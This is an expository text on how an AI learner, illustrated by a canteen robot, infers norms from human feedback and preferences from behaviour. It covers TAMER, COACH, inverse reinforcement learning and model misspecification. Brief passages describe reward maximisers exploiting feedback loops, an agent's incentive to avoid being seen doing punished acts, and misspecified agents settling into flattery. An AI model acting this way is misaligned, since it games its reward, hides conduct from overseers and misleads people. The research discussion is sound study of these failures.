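Suppose a cook values carrying plates one at a time at 2, in small stacks at 5 and on a trolley at 8. The cook's feedback is the value of what the robot does minus the value of what the cook has come to expect from it. If the robot has always carried plates one at a time, its first small stack gets +3. Once it has learned to use the trolley, the same small stack gets −3. If it always uses the trolley, it gets 0 for doing so.

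Their algorithm, COACH, puts the feedback directly into the policy. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the robot's choices, each piece of feedback changes them by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often.

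TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer starts giving fewer rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed put, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it once for staying. One reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so its reward estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely. COACH also learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to teach it.

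People's feedback fits the advantage model only roughly. When a dog took the safe detour a third time, it did what its trainer expected, so the model predicts feedback of about 0, but the step earned −18.3. Participants seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's habits and partly against the best route. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn poor behaviour whether trainers' feedback follows rewards, the target policy or the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. The algorithm also has to allow for the delay before a trainer responds. MacGlashan and colleagues matched feedback to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier, while in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a different task and different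 trainers required a delay of just over a second.

### Feedback as a message

Under the message reading, the robot asks which target behaviour would lead a teacher to give the feedback it has seen. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, write this as Bayes' rule over possible target policies π\*:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

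In the simplest version, the learner assumes that the teacher rewards actions that match the target and punishes those that do not. It then takes the action most likely to be correct.

Under this reading, one frown can teach the robot about other times of day too. Each of the 200 one-table rulebooks restricts a single table up to the end of some half-hour slot. If frowns are free of error, a frown for clearing the window table at half past one, the sixth slot, leaves only the five rulebooks that restrict this table until two or later. All five also forbid clearing it at noon, so the robot can learn not to do that without a frown at noon. A TAMER robot with a separate number for each table and slot would need another frown to learn this.

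Ho and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. In the first, 39 online participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each participant saw 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and responded to each step on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). The researchers could then add up the feedback a dog would receive on any route.

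Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive loop, a route that returned the dog to where it began with more reward than punishment. Walking up the path and back through the garden to the start, for example, gave the dog a total reward of 1.20 on average. Participants are very unlikely to have thought that dogs would dislike such a loop, because 35 of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. In a repeat with 80 people, half used only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used only words. Positive loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

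But participants didn't all mean the same thing by their feedback. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. The second group seem to have meant "this is a good place to be" rather than "this was the right move", so a learner that assumes the first group's style will misread them.

Two more experiments used a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. After two perfect days, the loop still yielded a reward of 0.67. In a separate group that saw seven perfect days, it yielded 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. Praise for correct steps shrank over time, as COACH assumes, but it didn't fall to zero, which is the advantage of an action that the dog always takes.

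The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Four programs treated it as reward and two as a message. Over ten game days, participants in all six conditions taught the learner to stay on the path. Only the learners that treated feedback as a message reliably went on to the house. The reward maximisers collected praise on the path, and their trainers didn't cut the rewards in response. The pattern was the same when the learner looked like a four-year-old boy.

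Among the reward maximisers, those that could plan ahead with a map of the yard generally did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. Greater capacity therefore made misinterpreting the feedback more harmful. All six programs, including the reward maximisers, learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished detours.

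These experiments show how people teach, but not how real children and dogs interpret the feedback. The virtual learners also had no source of reward except the teacher. A real dog gets tired from walking in circles, and a canteen robot that loses points for plates left standing has an incentive to stop.

Work on human punishment also favours the view that punishments are messages. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as a harmful one, and that in some situations they prefer the harmless kind. People who hand out sanctions presumably act on this expectation, though it isn't evidence that harmless punishments work. The frowns and silences that a newcomer meets are mostly harmless, so a learner that looks only at how much a sanction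 harms it will learn very little from them.

### What a sanction reveals about the punisher

The participants in these experiments only had to teach, but the waiter has his own work to do. He may frown because the plates will pile up at his sink, or because he dislikes the robot. To interpret the frown, a careful learner has to consider the act and the waiter's motives together.

Suppose a fair waiter frowns at 80 per cent of breaches and 10 per cent of other actions, as the robot assumed earlier, while a biased waiter frowns at 80 per cent of the robot's actions, whether or not they are breaches. If the robot starts with the same 10 per cent prior for the rule, how much one frown changes its belief in the rule depends on how much it already trusted the waiter to be fair.

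| Chance that the waiter is biased, before the frown | Chance of the rule, after | Chance that the waiter is biased, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 27% | 54% |
| 60% | 15% | 88% |

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the waiter is biased, the robot learns more from his frown about him than about the table. A second frown from him raises the probability of the rule only from 27 to 34 per cent, because bias would explain both frowns. A second frown from a colleague who is equally likely to be biased, but independently of the waiter, raises it to 55 per cent.

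Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, studied how observers interpret an authority's decision to punish. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants read about hypothetical societies and, before and after learning of a punishment, rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish the authority was, and whether it was biased for or against the person it punished. Their initial beliefs about the act and the authority affected how much the punishment changed their minds.

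In three pre-registered experiments with 1,254 people, Radkani and colleagues found that a Bayesian model that infers the motives and values behind a punishment matched these judgements. Participants with more and less authoritarian views also began with different beliefs about authorities, and the model predicts that watching the same punishment can push such people further apart. In the table above, two observers both start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the rule exists. After the same frown, the one who is nearly sure that the waiter is fair ends up at 40 per cent and the one who doubts it ends up at 15 per cent, though neither has reasoned badly. A newcomer that starts with the wrong idea of who is fair can therefore learn little about the norms, even if it takes in every sanction it sees.

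Punishers know that others are judging them, which complicates the inference further. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (2022) models a punisher who considers what observers will conclude about their values and motives when deciding whether to punish. A waiter who worries about seeming petty may ignore a breach when the manager is in the room. If the robot doesn't account for this worry, it may conclude that the rule doesn't apply when the manager is there.

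### Why sanctions carry little information

Even an honest frown over the window table is informative mainly because it is rare. In the example with 200 rulebooks, only five would produce a frown, so seeing one cuts the possibilities by a factor of 40 and gives the robot 5.3 bits. If no frown comes, the robot can rule out only those five. On average across both outcomes, the robot gains 0.17 bits from clearing the table.

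A correction usually gives a learner more information than a punishment does. If a tray could belong in any of five equally likely places and the robot picks a wrong one, a frown rules out that place and leaves four, which gives the robot about 0.3 bits of information. A cook who moves the tray to the right place gives it about 2.3 bits. To make the correction, the cook has to know the right place and take the trouble to show it, but the cook can frown without doing either.

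Many sanctions are even less explicit. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and exclusion among the usual ones, and note that online communities often remove or ignore people without explaining why. Exclusion also limits later evidence, since a newcomer that nobody talks to sees fewer examples of correct behaviour.

TAMER makes no update when it receives no feedback. Knox and Stone had a good reason for this, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. COACH doesn't change its policy either, so both algorithms miss the sanction when a community punishes by ignoring people. A learner that treats feedback as a message can use silence as evidence if it knows when to expect a response. If the staff thank the robot nine times in ten when there has been no breach, but only one time in ten after a breach, a missing thank-you multiplies the odds of a breach by nine.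 If the staff rarely thank anyone, a missing thank-you is almost no evidence of a breach.

Sanctions partly make up for this by reaching more than one person. When a waiter frowns at a new colleague for clearing the window table, the robot loses no points and receives no mark for its own behaviour, so the reward and label readings give it nothing to learn from. Under the message reading, it can learn as much about the rule as if the waiter had frowned at it. Human bystanders do learn this way. In four experiments with 890 people, *Crime Because Punishment* found that punishment signals that an act was harmful and affects moral judgements about it. A newcomer can therefore learn from other people's mistakes, but one unfair sanction can mislead everybody who sees it.

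### What each reading costs

TAMER needs little computation. For the canteen's 200 combinations of table and time, it can store 200 predictions and change one after each frown. The designers could instead store 30 numbers, one for each table and one for each time slot, and add the relevant two to make each prediction. But that version cannot represent the window-table rule, because the difference between its predictions for the window table and any other table would be the same all day. It would either clear the window table too early or keep avoiding it after two.

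COACH can use an equally small policy and doesn't have to predict anyone's feedback. But the trainer has to know what the robot usually does to judge whether it is improving, so a regular waiter can give this feedback and a temp on a first shift cannot.

A reward maximiser has to work out the long-run consequences of each action, so it does more computation than TAMER, and it often gets worse results with ordinary human teachers. It suits feedback that people have designed as an incentive and checked for loops of actions that the agent could repeat to collect reward. It also has a reason to avoid being seen doing things that people would punish.

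Treating feedback as a message usually takes the most computation. Even the nine-tile yard allows 2,592 target policies. The canteen allows 2^200 rulebooks, unless the robot knows a pattern that reduces them to about 200. If it also has to consider whether each of ten staff members is fair or biased, those 200 become 204,800 possibilities to consider. Keeping a separate estimate for each person would add only ten numbers, but the robot would then lose track of some connections, such as the possibility that either the rule exists or two particular waiters are biased.

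Shortening the list of hypotheses saves memory but can slow learning. Ho and colleagues gave one learner only the 398 policies that made sense if each tile had a fixed value of −1, 0 or 1. It learned more slowly than the learner with all 2,592 policies, because the shorter list initially favoured tasks in which the path itself was rewarding.

Reading feedback as a message takes more computation than treating it as a reward, and it has little advantage when the agent faces a single choice with immediate, honest feedback. Ho and colleagues point out that the two readings lead to the same behaviour when the task is only to pick one action, such as which lever to press. The window-table rule is close to this kind of task. A TAMER robot with 200 numbers could learn it from about six frowns, one for each half-hour slot before two, if the staff are fair and keep their standards steady. A robot that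 reads feedback as a message might need only two or three reactions, but that difference would hardly justify the extra computation.

The balance changes when the robot has to learn a long sequence of steps, when most of the evidence comes from sanctions on other people, or when a frown may depend more on the waiter than on the table. A robot with limited capacity could use labels by default and save the fuller inference for cases where people disagree, such as when one waiter frowns at something another has just thanked it for.

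## Inferring what people want from what they choose

The staff will not comment on most of what the robot does, but they work in front of it all day, and their choices are evidence of what they want. Researchers call inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the inverse problem to revealed preference in economics, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer.

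A robot could copy the staff without inferring a reward function, but it needs one to handle situations in which it has never seen them act, or to do the work better than they do. Christiano, in an essay on goal inference, also discusses how hard it is for a learner to find a better policy than the one it is learning from.

### From choices to a reward function

The robot can use Bayes' rule as it did with the frowns, except that its hypotheses are now candidate reward functions and its evidence is the staff's choices. The usual human model is Boltzmann-rational choice, which has this formula:

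$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here Q(s,a) is the action's long-run value to the person, and β measures how consistently the person chooses. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always take the best option. With only two options, the odds of choosing the better one are e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value between them.

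Suppose a cook can take plates to the kitchen on a trolley, which is fast but rattles, or by hand. A robot considers two possible accounts of her preferences. If she cares mainly about speed, the trolley is worth 2 points more to her than carrying by hand. If she cares mainly about quiet, carrying by hand is worth 1 point more. With β = 1, she would take the trolley 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. Starting from even odds, one trolley trip raises the probability that she cares mainly about speed to 77 per cent, and three trips raise it to 97 per cent. If she then carries a load by hand, it falls to 85 per cent.

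A robot that assumed the cook always took her best option would have ruled out both candidates after the last of the four trips, because under either candidate such a cook would never switch.

Finding Q takes the most computation. In this example the robot was given the values, but in a task with many steps it has to work out the consequences of each action separately for every candidate reward function. A learner with 200 candidates has to solve 200 planning problems before it can interpret a single choice.

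### Strong preferences and consistent choosers

Suppose the robot watches the cook for months and finds that she takes the trolley nine times in ten. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so β times the gap in value must be 2.2. If β is 1, she values the trolley 2.2 points more than carrying by hand. If β is 5, she values it only 0.44 points more but chooses more carefully. Watching her choose another thousand times would give the robot a better estimate of how often she takes the trolley, but it would not show which explanation is right.

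This is harmless for many purposes, because multiplying all of one person's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It matters when the robot has to weigh the cook's preference against something else. If the rattle lowers a waiter's reward by 1 point, and the robot can compare the two people's points at all, it should use the trolley when the cook's gap is 2.2 and carry by hand when it is 0.44.

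The robot can estimate β from a choice where it already knows the gap. Suppose it knows that the cook loses a tenth of a point for every minute that dirty plates stand on a table, and it sees her choose between two routines, one of which leaves them there ten minutes longer. The gap is 1 point, so she will pick the better routine 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 99 per cent if β is 5. This works only if she is as consistent about trolleys as she is about time.

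### What behaviour leaves open

Even when a person never makes mistakes, their choices can leave a learner unsure what they want. A cook who always walks the long way round the kitchen might be avoiding the heat of the oven or passing the radio to hear the news. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited evidence of a given kind would single out one answer. Watching the cook take the same route every day would not. Skalse and Abate call the reward function *partially identifiable* because several reward functions produce the same behaviour. Observing people in more settings rules some of them out. If someone moves the radio and the cook changes her route, the learner can infer that she was going that way to hear the news.

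Not knowing an agent's beliefs causes similar trouble. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and always picks the one it expects to work better. Two internal models of the disease would fit all the decisions and results an observer sees. The models favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system would pick for them. A robot that knows what the cook wants could likewise fail to predict what she will do in a new kitchen, because it doesn't know how she thinks the kitchen works.

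Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider people who make systematic mistakes. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy, which specifies what they would do in every situation, is then π = p(R). Even if the learner knows π perfectly, any reward function fits, because the learner can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π.

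Here are four explanations of the cook, all of which predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Speed, and some quiet | Fairly well, with some bad habits |
| Empty | Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| Circular | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Reversed | Slow, noisy work | So badly that she gets the opposite |

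A robot that accepted the reversed explanation and tried to help would make the work as slow and noisy as it could. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Any explanation of the cook can be run to produce her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the empty or the circular explanation. These two are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The reversed explanation differs from the intended one only by two changes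 of sign, so it is about as long. They also conjecture that the intended explanation is considerably longer than the empty and circular ones, in which case a learner that prefers simplicity would reject it.

### Testing the argument

The claim that any reward function fits the behaviour depends on placing no restrictions on the planner. Once designers rule out some planners, they rule out some reward functions too. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but argue that designers have to supply this restriction because the learner cannot infer it from the behaviour.

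The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which steps like changing a sign are short. This restriction is reasonable because a designer who could build the special language would already know which explanation was intended. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

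Their conjecture is the weakest part. They support it with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended explanation has to specify the size of every such effect. They add that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of separating wants from mistakes. But these arguments mostly show that the intended explanation is long. Any program that reproduces the cook's behaviour also has to contain her anchoring effects. If her actions really do come from wants and an imperfect planner, which is uncertain, the shortest program might have that same structure, and the empty explanation would be slightly longer.

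The reversed explanation remains possible even if the conjecture is false. A program that searches for the lowest score is as short as one that searches for the highest, so simplicity gives the robot no reason to think that the cook likes speed rather than hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity is not enough to infer preferences therefore looks right.

Extra assumptions can rule out these explanations. If the robot assumes that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, it can rule out the reversed explanation. If it also assumes that they care about only a few features, such as speed and noise, it can usually rule out the circular one too. A learner with limited capacity has to work with a short list of features anyway, so it avoids the problem, but only because its designers chose in advance what people might care about.

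*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many assumptions a learner would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner can then make sense of everything that psychologists and novelists have written about them. Without the labels, the learner could only treat that literature as more human behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate, so the learner would make large mistakes as soon as it went beyond the labelled cases. He argues that anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste, while hindsight bias is quite unlike either.

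Other evidence could reduce the number of assumptions needed. A reader's comment on Armstrong's essay proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a cook leaves her own pans until the evening but thanks the robot for washing them at once, her delay may be a bias rather than a preference. But she might approve of promptness only because it is respectable, so the robot still needs an assumption about whether to trust her actions or her approval.

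Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if her opponent Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he holds those cards. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but an observer could tell which one she has from the procedure she follows, if they knew what each part of it represented. An observer might be able to examine a software agent this way, but the canteen robot can't inspect a cook's brain.

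### Choosing a human model

Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the computer scientist Rohin Shah, explains that people don't pursue their goals optimally, and that designers could specify exactly how people fall short if they knew. Because they don't know, designers in practice have to pick an assumption about how people err, and they have at least four options.

Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice takes the least capacity, because the learner solves one planning problem per candidate and needs only one extra number, β. But the formula treats mistakes as random, and many are systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted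 to finish sooner. A learner that assumes random mistakes cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

Designers can build the biases they know about into the learner's model of how people plan. For example, people often prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but a month later some of them take the $100 at once rather than wait another day. Someone who anticipates this impatience may plan around it. A waiter who takes a longer route to avoid the cake counter may love cake but distrust himself. A learner whose model leaves out this bias would probably conclude that he dislikes cake. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that builds in this impatience or attitudes to risk. Each combination of biases needs its own planner, so if ten biases can each be present or absent, the learner has 1,024 planners to try with every candidate reward function.

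Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of simulated person planned optimally, one was short-sighted, two were inconsistently impatient, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Each kind also had a version with random noise in its choices. The researchers used a neural network as the planner. In one method, they trained it on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, no rewards were known, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

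Each learner's score is the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent would collect if it planned perfectly with the rewards the learner inferred. The table shows the average scores for the six noiseless people, the six noisy ones and all twelve.

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned the planner with no known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
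| Assumed Boltzmann-rational choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Assumed optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumed optimal choice, with exact planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

The last two learners made the same assumption about people, but the last one used an exact planning algorithm instead of a neural network. When people chose without noise, the exact algorithm scored about nine points higher. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their results support this for choices without noise, but when choices were noisy, both methods that learned the planner did far better than exact planning with the wrong assumption.

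Shah and colleagues also tested the method that uses no known rewards, this time without first training the network to plan well. The average score fell to 2.6 per cent. But when they moved the walls of the mazes, this version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. It predicted behaviour better while learning almost nothing about what the person wanted, the failure Armstrong and Mindermann warned about.

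The method used 8,000 tasks to learn the planner, with the person's choice given for every square of every maze, and it assumed that people plan the same way in all of them. A newcomer that has watched a cook for a week has far less data. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning people's biases from data and building in known ones.

A designer can also assume that people plan sensibly but stop early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's goals together with an *inference budget*, the amount of computation the person puts into a decision. Suppose a waiter uses the better of two sinks when both are in view, but goes to the worse one when reaching the better one requires working out a complicated route. A limited budget explains this change. If both routes are the same length, the Boltzmann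 formula can't explain it, because the formula depends only on the value of each option and not on how hard the option is to find.

Many planning algorithms improve their answer step by step, so a learner that runs one for 20 steps also obtains the answers that people with budgets of 1 to 19 steps would have reached. This saves the learner from planning separately for each budget, but it still has to plan as far ahead as the most careful person it is trying to understand.

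Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. But the agents were built to match the method's assumptions, so this was close to a best case. With human chess players, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves. A rival that also searched ahead, but varied how much players trusted their first instincts, predicted 43.77 per cent. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move, which suggests they measured something real. But everyone in a chess game wants to win, so the experiment did not test whether the method can infer what people want. In a game where the learner had to work out which colour a speaker meant, the two kinds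 of model did about equally well.

For the canteen robot, a model of Boltzmann-rational choice with one or two built-in biases is probably the best use of a small memory. A budget would be worth adding if the staff often had to plan several steps ahead.

### Learning a group's altruism from a cooking game

Inverse reinforcement learning can also detect differences between groups of people. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered in a 60-second round. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further. The participant could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but lost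 cooking time by doing so. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a program, which asked for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants 0.14. The researchers then trained a separate agent on each group's play. They used 2,958 recordings of a player carrying an onion, 476 of which ended at the bridge. The reward function was a small neural network with 18 inputs, such as the player's position and whether the other chef had an onion.

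The training program starts with a guess at the reward function and works out, by reinforcement learning, how an agent with those rewards would play. It then compares how often the agent and the human players are in each situation. If people are at the bridge more often than the agent, the program raises the reward for being there. It repeats this process until the frequencies match closely. This in effect applies the Boltzmann assumption to whole sequences of actions.

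The agent trained on Latino players valued the other chef having an onion at 0.27, and the agent trained on White players valued it at 0.08, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1. Oliveira and colleagues then changed the kitchen layout six times without retraining. In every layout, the reward function learned from Latino players favoured sharing more than the one learned from White players.

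The researchers also tested the learned values in a new task, in which an agent with a good income decides at each step whether to give a unit of money to a poorer one. The agent that had learned to value sharing more donated more often. But the researchers had themselves translated "the other agent has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource", so the agent didn't have to discover that the two situations were alike. They also collected no data on how people from either group behave in the donation task, so it is unknown whether the agents matched them.

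The difference between the groups may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group but 52 per cent of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The difference in sharing remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the agents on the uncorrected data. The group averages also differed by only 0.10 onions, less than half the standard deviation within either group, so an agent that has learned a group's average will often be wrong about an individual member.

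A single fixed reward for sharing also leaves out how people respond to one another. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them received onions from the other chef. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help shared about twice as much as they had at first, while the amount the others shared hardly changed.

The learned value also doesn't show whether players were acting on a preference or a norm. Some may have put onions on the bridge because they enjoyed helping, and others because they thought it rude to ignore a request, but the agent would have learned the same number in either case.

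## How a wrong model of people distorts the inferred preferences

No model of people is exactly right. The effect depends on whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred preferences, and on whether the robot can correct for it by watching people for longer.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose a cook decides each evening whether to scrub her pans or leave them dirty. Leaving them is worth 1 point to her immediately. Scrubbing them gives her a clean kitchen in the morning, which is worth 3 points to her then. But she is short-sighted, and in the evening she counts the clean kitchen at only a fifth of its value. Scrubbing then seems worth 0.6 points, and by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 she leaves the pans dirty on 60 per cent of evenings.

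The robot assumes that she is far-sighted and counts the morning at nine-tenths of its value. It considers two hypotheses, that a clean kitchen is worth 3 points to her and that it is worth nothing. A far-sighted cook who valued it at 3 would leave the pans on only 15 per cent of evenings, while one who didn't care would leave them on 73 per cent. She actually leaves them on 60 per cent, which is much closer to 73. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her leave the pans on six of ten evenings, it will put the odds at 115 to 1 that she doesn't care. After twenty evenings at the same rate, the odds are about 13,000 to 1.

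Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general when none of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is true. That is the robot's situation, because each of its hypotheses combines a reward function with the wrong human model. As evidence accumulates, the posterior ends up inside a fixed set of hypotheses. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains which ones. If P(y) is the true probability of an observation y and Q(y) is the probability under a hypothesis, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

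$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the hypothesis predicts perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over time, the average logarithm of that ratio approaches the difference between their divergences, so the learner ends up with the hypotheses whose divergence is smallest. For the cook, the divergence is 0.51 for the true hypothesis, "worth 3 points", and 0.04 for "worth nothing", so an average evening multiplies the odds against the truth by about 1.6.

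Considering more hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to learners with infinitely many hypotheses. These learners also end up near the hypotheses that predict best, which may not be the ones that best describe what the person wants.

A learner can become sure of one of two hypotheses even when both are equally bad. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a learner that considers only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 when the truth is 0.5. Suppose a robot believes that a cook plays the radio on either 20 or 80 per cent of days, but she decides by tossing a coin. Each day multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 4 in one direction or the other. After 100 days, there is a better than one in three chance that the numbers of days with and without the radio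 differ by ten or more, which puts the odds for one hypothesis at a million to one or higher. A few months later, the robot may be just as sure of the other hypothesis. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never converges.

A learner that acts on its beliefs can make its errors worse, because its actions affect what it sees next. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses such AI agents and finds that an agent with a wrong model can settle into flattering people even where honesty is clearly the better policy.

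### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a way to work out which errors a human model can tolerate. Let f be the human model that the learner assumes, and g the real process by which people turn wants into behaviour. A person with the reward function R\* behaves as g(R\*). The learner looks for a reward function R_h that would produce the same behaviour under its own model:

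$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every R_h the learner could find this way is close enough to R\*. Skalse and Abate also require that f gives good answers when it is correct, and that it can produce any behaviour that g produces.

In the cook's case, the morning has a weight of 0.9 in f and 0.2 in g. If the robot can now consider any value v for the clean kitchen, it solves 0.9 × v = 0.2 × 3 and concludes that v is 0.67 instead of 3. If it could wash the pans for her only by putting off another job worth 1 point to her, it would do the other job and leave the kitchen dirty.

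Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are close enough: the looser requires them to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Under the stricter standard, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. Under the looser one, it works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The cook doesn't qualify, because scrubbing is better for her and she does it on only 40 per cent of evenings. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally can't tolerate any error in that assumption under either standard.

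These standards do not distinguish a tiny error from a huge one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, at distance 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. The same holds if it is wrong about how the person thinks the world works. Both results apply to the Boltzmann model, the assumption of optimal choice and almost any other sensible model of people.

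For example, two cooks, Anna and Ben, carry pans from the stove to the storeroom, either directly or with a stop at the counter. Both count a reward one step later at 0.8 of its value. Ben's rewards are the same as Anna's, except that he gets 80 points more for reaching the counter and 100 points less for going on from there. These changes cancel, since 80 − 0.8 × 100 = 0, so he behaves exactly like Anna. A robot that watches them and assumes a factor of 0.9 will therefore infer the same reward function for both. But at 0.9 the changes make the stop worth 10 points less under Ben's rewards than under Anna's. If the stop is 5 points better than the direct route under Anna's rewards, it is 5 points worse under Ben's, so the robot must be wrong about at least one of them.

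A smaller error in the discount factor can produce the same gap of 10 if the numbers are larger. If the cooks' real figure were 0.89, Ben would need 890 points more and 1,000 points less. With well-chosen changes of this kind, two people can behave identically but want nearly opposite things. Any single answer the robot gives will then be off by about half the scale or more for at least one of them. Judging by the cooks' own discount factor doesn't help, because very different reward functions then fit equally well under the robot's model.

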